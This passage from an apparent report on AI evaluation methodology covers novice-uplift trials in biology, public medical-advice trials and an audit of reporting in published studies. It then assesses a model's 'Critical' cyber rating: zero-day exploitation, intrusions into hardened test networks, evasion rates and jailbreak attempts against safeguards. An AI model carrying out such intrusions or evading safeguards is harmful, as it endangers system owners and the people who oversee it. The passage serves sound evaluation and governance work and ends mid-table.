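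In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, and only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which makes practical skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right components and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

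The 41% may be too high an estimate of how the others would have done with a correct plan, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Practical skill mattered too, since 17 people with a workable plan still failed. But about half of those who requested materials had a plan that couldn't have worked, however skilled they were.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes, and give good advice more reliably when the prompt is poor. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. Better advice doesn't guarantee more uplift, since users still have to act on the advice.

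### Medical advice for the public

In the laboratory trial, nobody could compare the participants' results with those of the models alone, because the models could not do the physical work. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) could make that comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, because their task needed only a written answer.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two medical scenarios from a set of ten. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, habits and medical history, including details that didn't matter. Participants had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

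Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group contributed 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
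|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Control group | about 48% at most | no significant difference from people using a model |

The 48% is an upper bound on the control group's success rate. Bean and colleagues report that the group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using models. Fewer than 34.5% of the people using models succeeded, so their odds were below 0.345 / 0.655 = 0.53. The control group's odds were therefore below 1.76 × 0.53 = 0.93, which corresponds to a rate of 48%.

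Access to a model therefore made people worse at naming conditions, even though the models did this almost perfectly on their own. Part of the gap may come from the marking, which counted an answer as correct if any condition it listed was right. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

The gap was much smaller for the level of care, because the models weren't very good at choosing it either. On their own, their accuracy ranged from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o, and Llama 3 was not significantly better than the people using it. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

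### Where the conversations went wrong

The transcripts show that performance dropped at two stages. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with a participant they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants then included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. Even if every correct condition in those answers came from the model, participants passed on a correct suggestion in only about half of the conversations that contained one.

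The first loss came partly from people giving the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message left out some of the information needed for a correct answer. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask for the missing information, but the models' replies often contained no such questions or too few.

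The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This sensitivity to wording would lower a benchmark score only a little, but it could have killed the second person.

The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants therefore chose hardly better than they would have at random. Some relied on poor signs of accuracy, such as how confident the model seemed. A model with the same medical knowledge might have helped more if it had ranked its suggestions and explained how to tell them apart.

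### Exam questions and simulated patients

Neither of the usual tests would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The models' scores correlated little with those of the people using them.

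The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge, read the scenario, and consulted one of the three models before answering. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, better than people on both measures. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

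A simulation that overestimates success could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the human scores to the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that scenarios with simulated scores 10 points higher also had human scores 10 points higher. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. The slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, and a better simulated patient might make the predictions more accurate. But a simulated patient that describes its symptoms clearly and accepts good advice leaves out the behaviour that caused most of the failures.

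### User skill as a condition

Both trials varied the help people had and fixed nearly everything else.

| Condition | Biology trial | Medical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Help, which varied | Models and the internet, or the internet alone | One of three models, or the person's usual sources |
| Users | Novices in the Boston area | A sample resembling the UK adult population |
| Training in using models | Four hours, for both groups | None reported |
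| Time | Eight weeks | Up to two scenarios, one after the other |
| Models | The best available in June to August 2025 | Three leading models of 2024 |

The results are success rates under those conditions. On the conditional analysis of ability, they can't show that a capability is absent, because it might appear with other users, more training, more time or newer models. In the medical trial, the models' own scores show that it was present. If a user had typed in the whole scenario and asked the same question, the model would probably have named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time.

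The laboratory participants also used the models lightly compared with an automated test. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while a single run of The Last Ones can use up to 100 million. Four in ten participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way to ask what went wrong in an experiment.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the value of skilled use, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the models heavily, and people who are struggling may ask more questions. Token counts also don't measure how good the questions were. Prior experience with language models made no significant difference to the uplift, but with 153 people, only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

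Novices did gain a lot when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little experience of complex biology experiments on difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Accuracy was low to begin with, and a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, describes the gain as a rise from about 5% to 17%.

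As in the medical trial, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, but here the uplift was clearly positive. A large elicitation gap can therefore occur whether the model helps or harms the user's performance. Which happens depends on how well people would have done without the model, and most people are better at looking up a headache than novices are at solving a virology problem.

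Experts may get more from the same model than novices. Hong and colleagues contrast their results with reports of AI systems speeding up trained researchers, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a more precise question. A trial on novices is the right test of whether AI lets many more people attempt something dangerous, but it could miss a large effect on the few who already have some of the skills. According to METR, trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

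### Are trials too slow?

A trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. Setting up and running the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. For example, SecureBio's testers received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model 22 days later, on 17 November.

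METR proposes running trials alongside the release schedule instead of before each release. Developers would keep testing every model with benchmarks, and a trial about twice a year would check what the scores mean for real users. If decision-makers needed continuous evidence, researchers could recruit participants continuously and give them new models as they appeared. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. Letting participants use an additional model costs little, but comparing it with the others would cost more because it would take many more participants to produce enough successes in each group.

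This plan works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't suit models with published parameters.

Another problem is that a model may change during a trial, so that participants in the same group end up using different systems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The solutions they collected include versioned snapshots, which keep one version of a model available for the whole study, and phased rollouts, which give some people a new model earlier than others so that researchers can compare the two groups. A snapshot makes it clearer which system the result describes, but that system will be older by the time the study ends. Phased rollouts are more practical for office work than for dangerous biology, where researchers can't just watch what users do.

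Control groups are also getting harder to recruit. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, reports that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. It suggests comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor, which measures how much the newer model adds, not how much AI adds overall. Three successive gains of 30% would multiply the success rate by 2.2, but only if the tasks and the users' skills stayed the same.

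Asking new models the questions from an old trial is much faster. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that this can show which mistakes have disappeared, but not what users would have done with the better answers. Other tests leave out the user. One, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. That test is relevant to someone with access to an automated laboratory, but a novice would still have to do the work by hand.

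## What published evaluations disclose: an audit of 18,574 papers

Most people who want to know whether AI can diagnose a rash or mark an essay will look for a published study instead of running a test. They can apply its result to the systems they use only if the researchers reported which model they tested and how they set it up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audits how often researchers report these details. Its September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers.

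### How the audit found and read the papers

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". The search produced 112,303 candidates. A paper qualified if it tested at least one named language model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The audit focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, with a sixth group for everything else. A check on two large topics suggests that the search found about 60% of the relevant papers, and that the papers it missed used models at least as dated as those in the papers it found.

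A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read every title and abstract. It recorded which models the researchers tested, which settings they described, and whether they drew a conclusion about those models or about AI in general. It also read the full text of 4,766 papers with usable PDFs, about a quarter of the total.

Two people independently coded a sample to check this work. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.76 on whether a conclusion was about AI in general and 0.68 on which model was the main one tested. Gringras and Salahshoor's plan required them to stop and fix the problem if agreement on the second question fell below 0.80. They instead fixed it afterwards, by having a program pick the strongest model on each paper's list, and did not repeat the human coding.

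### Ten points behind, or three and a half

In this audit, the frontier is the strongest model publicly available on the day of a test. Gringras and Salahshoor measured each paper's distance from the frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fixes the index at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A paper's gap is the frontier's score minus the score of the strongest model in the paper. If researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when the frontier was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), the gap would be 7.9 points.

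The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate one. About 17% of those papers tested the frontier model itself.

The calculation requires the date of the test, which researchers gave in only 18.4% of the full texts. For the other papers, the audit assumes that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In 1,897 papers, researchers named the main model only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. The main analysis treats these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how the median changes with the assumptions.

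| Assumption | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| "ChatGPT" means GPT-4o in tests after GPT-4o's release | 9.01 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated test date | 3.52 |

A tested model can hardly outscore the strongest one available, so a positive gap was almost guaranteed, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. The size of the gap is informative, but it depends heavily on details that researchers left out.

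At least two things could explain why the median gap is only 3.52 points for papers with stated dates. Real tests may have taken place earlier than the audit assumes, since assuming a one-year delay gives a similar median for all the papers. The dated papers are also a different selection, because full texts were easier to get for papers from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap for 2024 was only 2.21 points.

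The results also depend on which model "ChatGPT" is taken to mean. Assuming GPT-3.5 Turbo overstated the gap in 119 of the 189 papers whose full text named the actual OpenAI model, and understated it in none. But assuming a newer model often understates the gap. Of 75 such tests run after GPT-4o came out, 46 used an older model.

In a linear fit, the gap widens by 4.07 points a year, and the slope is positive under every assumption about dates. But the change wasn't steady, as the median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 on. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in published papers improved at about two thirds of that pace.

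### Older models, lower tiers and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a paper can fall short of the best available system. The simplest is using an old model. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

Researchers may also have tested a lower-tier model, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. In 4,014 papers, the same company had released a stronger model within 90 days of the tested one, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. This doesn't show that tier is a problem in most papers, because the comparison includes only papers where such a model existed. The median is also sensitive to the 90-day cutoff. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release by one day, to the date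 OpenAI gives, reduces the median to 8.54 points.

The last component is the configuration, meaning the settings, tools, prompt and scaffold. The index can't measure any loss from a poor configuration, because Epoch uses each model's best score on each benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore counted how often researchers reported their settings. Among 1,044 papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 23 abstracts (2.2%) disclosed whether reasoning was on. Of 524 full texts, 111 (21.2%) did. The full-text percentage is a fairer measure of researchers' habits, since an abstract has little room for settings, but many readers see only the abstract.

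Researchers described their prompting in 71.9% of the full texts. They reported whether the model had tools in only 5.6% of the texts where it could have used them. They disclosed every applicable setting in just 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%). These counts don't measure whether researchers chose the settings well.

Missing details do more harm when conclusions extend beyond the tested models. Researchers generalised to "AI" or language models as a class in an estimated 52.5% of abstracts. DeepSeek's count was about 42%, but it missed roughly a quarter of the general claims that the human coders found, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the figure upwards. Using only one coder's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. A general conclusion isn't always a mistake. Researchers who tested ten leading models have better grounds for one than researchers who tested a single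 cheap model, but the audit counts both the same way.

### Nine losses of a tenth

Small shortcomings in a configuration could combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine factors, such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, that each retain 90% of a model's capability. Together they retain 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At 95% each, they retain 63%.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one removes the same share of capability regardless of the others. Gringras and Salahshoor call this a simplification. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems with both reasoning and a code interpreter, and 60% if it loses either one. Each loss retains 75%, so multiplying predicts 45% with neither (80% × 0.75 × 0.75). But reasoning and the interpreter may both serve mainly to catch arithmetic errors, so each makes up for the loss of the other, and losing both could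 reduce success to 20%. Or the model may be unable to use the interpreter without reasoning, in which case removing the interpreter after reasoning is off changes nothing and success stays at 60%.

The audit also includes a diagram in which each factor sets a ceiling and the lowest ceiling limits the result. Under that assumption, nine factors at 90% would leave 90%, not the 39% that comes from multiplying them. Real factors do interact. In Starace's comparison, the same change of scaffold made Gemini more accurate and Haiku less accurate.

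Gringras and Salahshoor also work through an example with public results from SWE-bench Verified, in which nine factors reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score from 80.8% to 9.9%, about 12% of the original. But four of the factors also involve a change of model. The scaffold factor, which retains only 53% of the score, comes from a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six of the nine factors are estimates based on other public comparisons, and nobody measured the 9.9%. The example shows how losses might accumulate, but it doesn't show how much a typical paper loses.

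### Dated tests can still be right

The audit can't show that any particular finding is wrong. A study that reports failures by GPT-4o mini may describe GPT-4o mini accurately, and a stronger model with better tools might fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any experiments, and they decided in advance not to name papers as bad examples. They also can't tell how much of the gap comes from slow publication, the cost of access or researchers' choices.

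In the audit, there was no sign that papers with negative conclusions had larger gaps than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. This counts against the idea that weak models were producing many of the discouraging findings, since negative papers should then have had larger gaps. The test is indirect because it compares different papers on different tasks.

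### What three reporting schemes ask for

The 2023 proposal in *Science* was mostly about publishing results for every test item. Several newer schemes also cover the set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items for papers that test existing models. They want journals to reject papers without review if any of three core items is missing: the exact model version, whether the claim is about the frontier or a particular tier, and whether reasoning was on. Authors could supply all three in about two sentences.

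The checklist's separate specification has a different rule for rejection, based on the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules. Their results support making the date compulsory, since their median ranges from 3.83 to 14.84 depending on the test date.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, so a list of settings isn't enough. Averaging treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory gives more credit for hard questions, and other theories treat capability as a set of separate skills. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the results of seven small open models. One model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on the sarcasm task, which had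 easier questions. The models rated higher on social reasoning under a theory that included world knowledge as a separate skill, because some of their failures could then be attributed to missing knowledge.

Jo and Wilson argue that choosing a score already involves assumptions, and that stating them needn't slow anyone down. This is their reply to developers who regard benchmarks as quick engineering tools that don't need a theory. On their Evaluation Card, testers state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. The meaning of a higher score matters a great deal for oversight. In their main example, Jo and Wilson define capability as performance averaged over natural wordings of a question, while someone testing for dangerous skills usually wants to know the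 best performance under any wording.

STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting on benchmarks of chemical and biological skills and gives half credit for partial compliance. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can still comply.

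| Field | VERSIO-AI | Evaluation Card | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Date of the test | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt, tools and scaffold | Yes | Only which factors were fixed or averaged over | Yes, in detail for full credit |
| Active safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| How answers were marked | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison with people or another baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
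| Meaning of the score | Whether the claim is about the frontier or a tier | The theory of capability | Which scores would indicate that a dangerous skill is present or absent |
| Results under other conditions | No | No, only other analyses of the results | Yes, or a statement that there are none |

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None gave full details of elicitation, and none specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

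### A record for an invented test

A useful record can be short. This example combines fields from all three schemes to describe an invented test in which a model checks prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model D, version of 14 October 2026, through the company's programming interface |
| Test dates | 2–4 November 2026 |
| Scope of the claim | This version with these settings, not AI in general |
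| Meaning of the score | Share of prescriptions on which the model finds every dangerous interaction and reports no false ones; all count equally |
| Held fixed | Reasoning on; one prompt; no web search, drug database or scaffold; 8,000 tokens |
| Averaged over | 200 prescriptions, one attempt each |
| Marking | By a program, against a list that two pharmacists agreed on |
| Comparison | 12 pharmacists without reference works: 81% |
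| Result | 64% (95% interval 57% to 71%) |
| Other conditions tried | None, because of cost |

A reader can tell from this record that the result isn't about later models or a model with a drug database, but not how well Model D would do with the database.

### Disclosing a condition and varying it

Jo and Wilson's notation makes the limitation precise. They write the result on a question as

result = θ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + noise

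where θ is the model's capability on that question, and s, r and g are the shifts that the wording, the settings and the context cause. Testing more questions averages out the noise. If every question runs with the same settings, however, the test can measure only the sum of θ and that shift. Disclosing the settings lets other people repeat the test, but they can't work out the size of the shift until someone tries different settings.

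OpenAI's report on o3 is a real example. It disclosed that a virology test had asked for a single correct answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to select all the correct answers. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone relying on the first result would have seen no progress between the models, although OpenAI had described the format accurately. (SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report, and the two sets of questions differed slightly.)

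STREAM comes closest to requiring varied conditions. Its criteria include reporting results under major alternatives, such as different tools or levels of safeguards. But McCaslin and colleagues also give full credit to developers who state that they tried no alternatives and explain why. That is reasonable for a standard that grades only reporting, and readers still learn from the statement that the effect of other conditions is unknown.

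One disclosed configuration is enough for some purposes. A hospital that will use Model D exactly as in the record needs no other result if its prescriptions resemble the 200 in the test. A single configuration can also show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. The most concerning abstracts in the audit report a single configuration and make a general claim that AI fails.

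Testing every combination of settings would be too expensive for most researchers, since nine settings with two options each have 512 combinations. Changing one setting at a time takes only 10 runs, including the original, but doesn't reveal interactions between settings. Testing every pair of changes as well brings the total to 46. Even one extra run is worthwhile if the testers vary a condition that users are likely to change. The right time to choose that condition is while designing the test, and NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's guide to automated evaluation, covers elicitation experiments together with test design.

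Suppose the testers in the invented example had also run Model D with a drug database, and it had scored 91%. A hospital that had seen only the 64% score might have rejected the model, even if the hospital's prescribing software already contained such a database.

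## Using conditions in a decision: the "Critical" cyber threshold

AI developers face a choice like the hospital's, but with higher stakes, when they check a new model against a capability threshold, the level at which they have said safeguards must change. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets two such thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and GPT-6 Astra is the first it has rated Critical.

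A model is Critical if it meets either of two criteria, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats from the framework. To meet the exploit criterion, a model must be able to find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, and develop working ways to use them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A hardened system is one that its owners have set up to resist attack. To meet the attack criterion, a model must be able to invent a new strategy for a cyberattack and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

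| | Exploit criterion | Attack criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None | None after someone sets the goal |
| Targets | Many hardened critical systems in real use | Hardened targets |
| What the model is given | Left open | A high-level goal and nothing more |
| What it must produce | Working exploits, at all levels of severity | A novel attack, complete from end to end |

The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, a budget, a time limit, the model's tools, its starting access, or whether anyone is defending the target. In the earlier notation, where a model is able to do something if p(B) ≥ r for some conditions B, the definition fixes part of B and leaves r open.

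### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert advice. It responded by pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricting network and tool access during tests, and monitoring the model for risky actions during training and evaluation.

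"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker finding than "meets the threshold", but acting on it makes sense because a few days of failed tests would not have shown that the capability was absent. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have stayed under the old controls in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a firmer finding on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working exploits for them.

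The benchmark results are for Astra with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, not for the version most customers use. The decision to release Astra rested partly on tests with the safeguards on. When testers tried to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. This calculation shows why the refusal rate alone couldn't justify the release, but it doesn't estimate the real risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring.

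OpenAI's September wording is also looser than the definition. The exploit criterion excludes human intervention, whereas the announcement describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step". If an expert picked the target and redirected the model once a day, the model would fit the announcement's description but not the criterion. OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts did in the assessments they led.

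### FrontierCyber: results by difficulty

Irregular, the security company that proposed measuring cost per success, also tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. The challenges are grouped by how hard Irregular predicted they would be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

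| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the lowest three levels. The predictions evidently don't capture what makes a challenge hard for these models, so results at one level may not carry over to the next.

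Sol's zero on the Elite challenges is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, at most 31 of the 226 challenges were Elite, because Sol solved less than 17.5% of every group and its 34 successes therefore require at least 195 challenges outside the Elite group. Failing all 31 would still be compatible with a true success rate of 9% on challenges of that kind, and if there were fewer, the true rate could be higher. Irregular also doesn't report the scaffold or the token budget, so it is hard to judge how much a better set-up might have improved the result.

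Irregular concludes that the capabilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. One of Astra's successes was against part of a common browser with a standard protection switched off, and a complete attack on an ordinary installation would have needed a further step. OpenAI's experts reported a complete success against a hardened browser. Both findings can be right, since the targets and probably the effort were different. OpenAI's success supports a claim that the capability exists, despite Irregular's failures, but those failures matter for a claim about "many" systems.

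Astra's results on Irregular's smaller tests were uneven. It succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at research on software flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. Sol's evasion rate was 51%, so the skill that would matter most against an alert defender had barely changed between the two models.

### Zero Energy

AISI published its own test three months after OpenAI's rating. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, the weakly defended network in the inference-compute study, Zero Energy had no deliberately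 planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether a model could discover a way in by itself.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 78%, but only on this one network.

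*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach internal systems more easily than they should have.

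Other differences point the opposite way, or in no clear direction. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. Zero Energy was also small and tidy. It lacked the cloud services, real users and forgotten old machines that most real networks have, and forgotten machines often help attackers. So the result may overstate or understate what Astra could do to a real company.

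Sol failed every attempt at the same task, so easy conditions can't fully explain Astra's success, although they may have been necessary for it.

### Which conditions were tested

The table sets each part of OpenAI's definition against the most relevant evidence.

| Condition in the definition | Most relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No human intervention | Zero Energy, where nobody helped the models | Tested for attacks, unclear for exploits |
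| Only a high-level goal | Zero Energy, where the models had an objective and no further guidance | Tested, with a narrow objective |
| A novel strategy | AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges | Tested, but a matter of judgment |
| Hardened targets | Zero Energy, OpenAI's browser and operating system, Irregular's challenges | Tested, with mixed results |
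| Many critical systems in real use | A limited selection of products in OpenAI's and Irregular's tests | Inferred |
| All levels of severity | A selection of flaws, many of them serious | Inferred |

The attack criterion now has better evidence than the exploit criterion, though most of that evidence appeared after the rating. Since a model has to meet only one criterion, the rating looks right. AISI also says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

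This depends on what "hardened" means. If it refers only to how a network is built, Zero Energy qualifies, apart from its missing protections. If it also requires staff who investigate alerts and shut intruders out, none of these tests included a hardened target. Irregular's evasion result suggests that defenders could make a large difference, but nobody has published a figure for Astra with defenders present. AISI had already listed active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts among the features its ranges lacked.

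### Six ways to present one set of results

A decision-maker rarely sees every run, so someone has to choose how to present them. In the following invented example, a developer has promised to restrict access to any model that can break into hardened test networks in at least 25% of attempts. The developer tests Model E on basic and hardened networks, with $10 or $100 of computing per attempt, using ten set-ups that each have their own prompt and scaffold. Each set-up gets 20 attempts in each row of the table, for a total of 800.

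| Network | Budget per attempt | Average of ten set-ups | Second-best set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Basic | $100 | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Hardened | $10 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Hardened | $100 | 12% | 35% | 40% |

Model E's overall success rate is 39.5%, which is above 25%, but its success rate on hardened networks is 6.5%. The overall rate is also easy to raise without changing the model, by adding more basic networks to the test.

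If the developer reports only the averages, the highest figure for hardened networks is 12%, so the model seems safe to release. The table of conditions also shows that success on hardened networks almost vanishes when spending is limited to $10, so another option is to limit how much each customer can spend on a task. That would help only if attackers couldn't divide the work among several accounts.

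**An ability profile.** Suppose basic networks are at level 3 on a scale of network security and hardened ones are at level 5. A logistic curve through the average success rates (72.5% on basic networks and 6.5% on hardened ones) crosses 50% at about level 3.5, well below 5, so the developer releases the model. A full profile, like those in ADeLe, would add levels for other abilities. If it showed that Model E was weak at evasion, the developer would know that live monitoring was a promising safeguard.

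Success on hardened networks rises from 1% at a budget of $10 to 12% at $100 and shows no sign of levelling off. At $1,000, it would reach 23% if it gained another 11 points, or 65% if it followed a logistic curve and the log-odds rose by the same amount again. These two extrapolations lead to opposite decisions, so the developer should run the test at $1,000 before deciding.

**A conditional quantile** is a figure that only a chosen share of set-ups exceed, calculated separately for each set of conditions. For hardened networks at $100, the 90th percentile is 35%, meaning one set-up in ten did better. An attacker who tries several set-ups and keeps a good one will get close to this figure, not the average of 12%. If the developer bases its decision on this quantile, it restricts access.

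**A lower bound with untested conditions listed.** The 40% success rate of the best of ten set-ups may be partly luck, so the developer runs that set-up on 100 new attempts, and 36 succeed. It can then report, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 28% with a $100 budget and no defenders present. It also reports that it hasn't tested larger budgets, fine-tuning, live defenders or expert help. The developer restricts access and can test those conditions next.

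| Presentation | What the decision-maker sees | Decision under the 25% rule |
|---|---|---|
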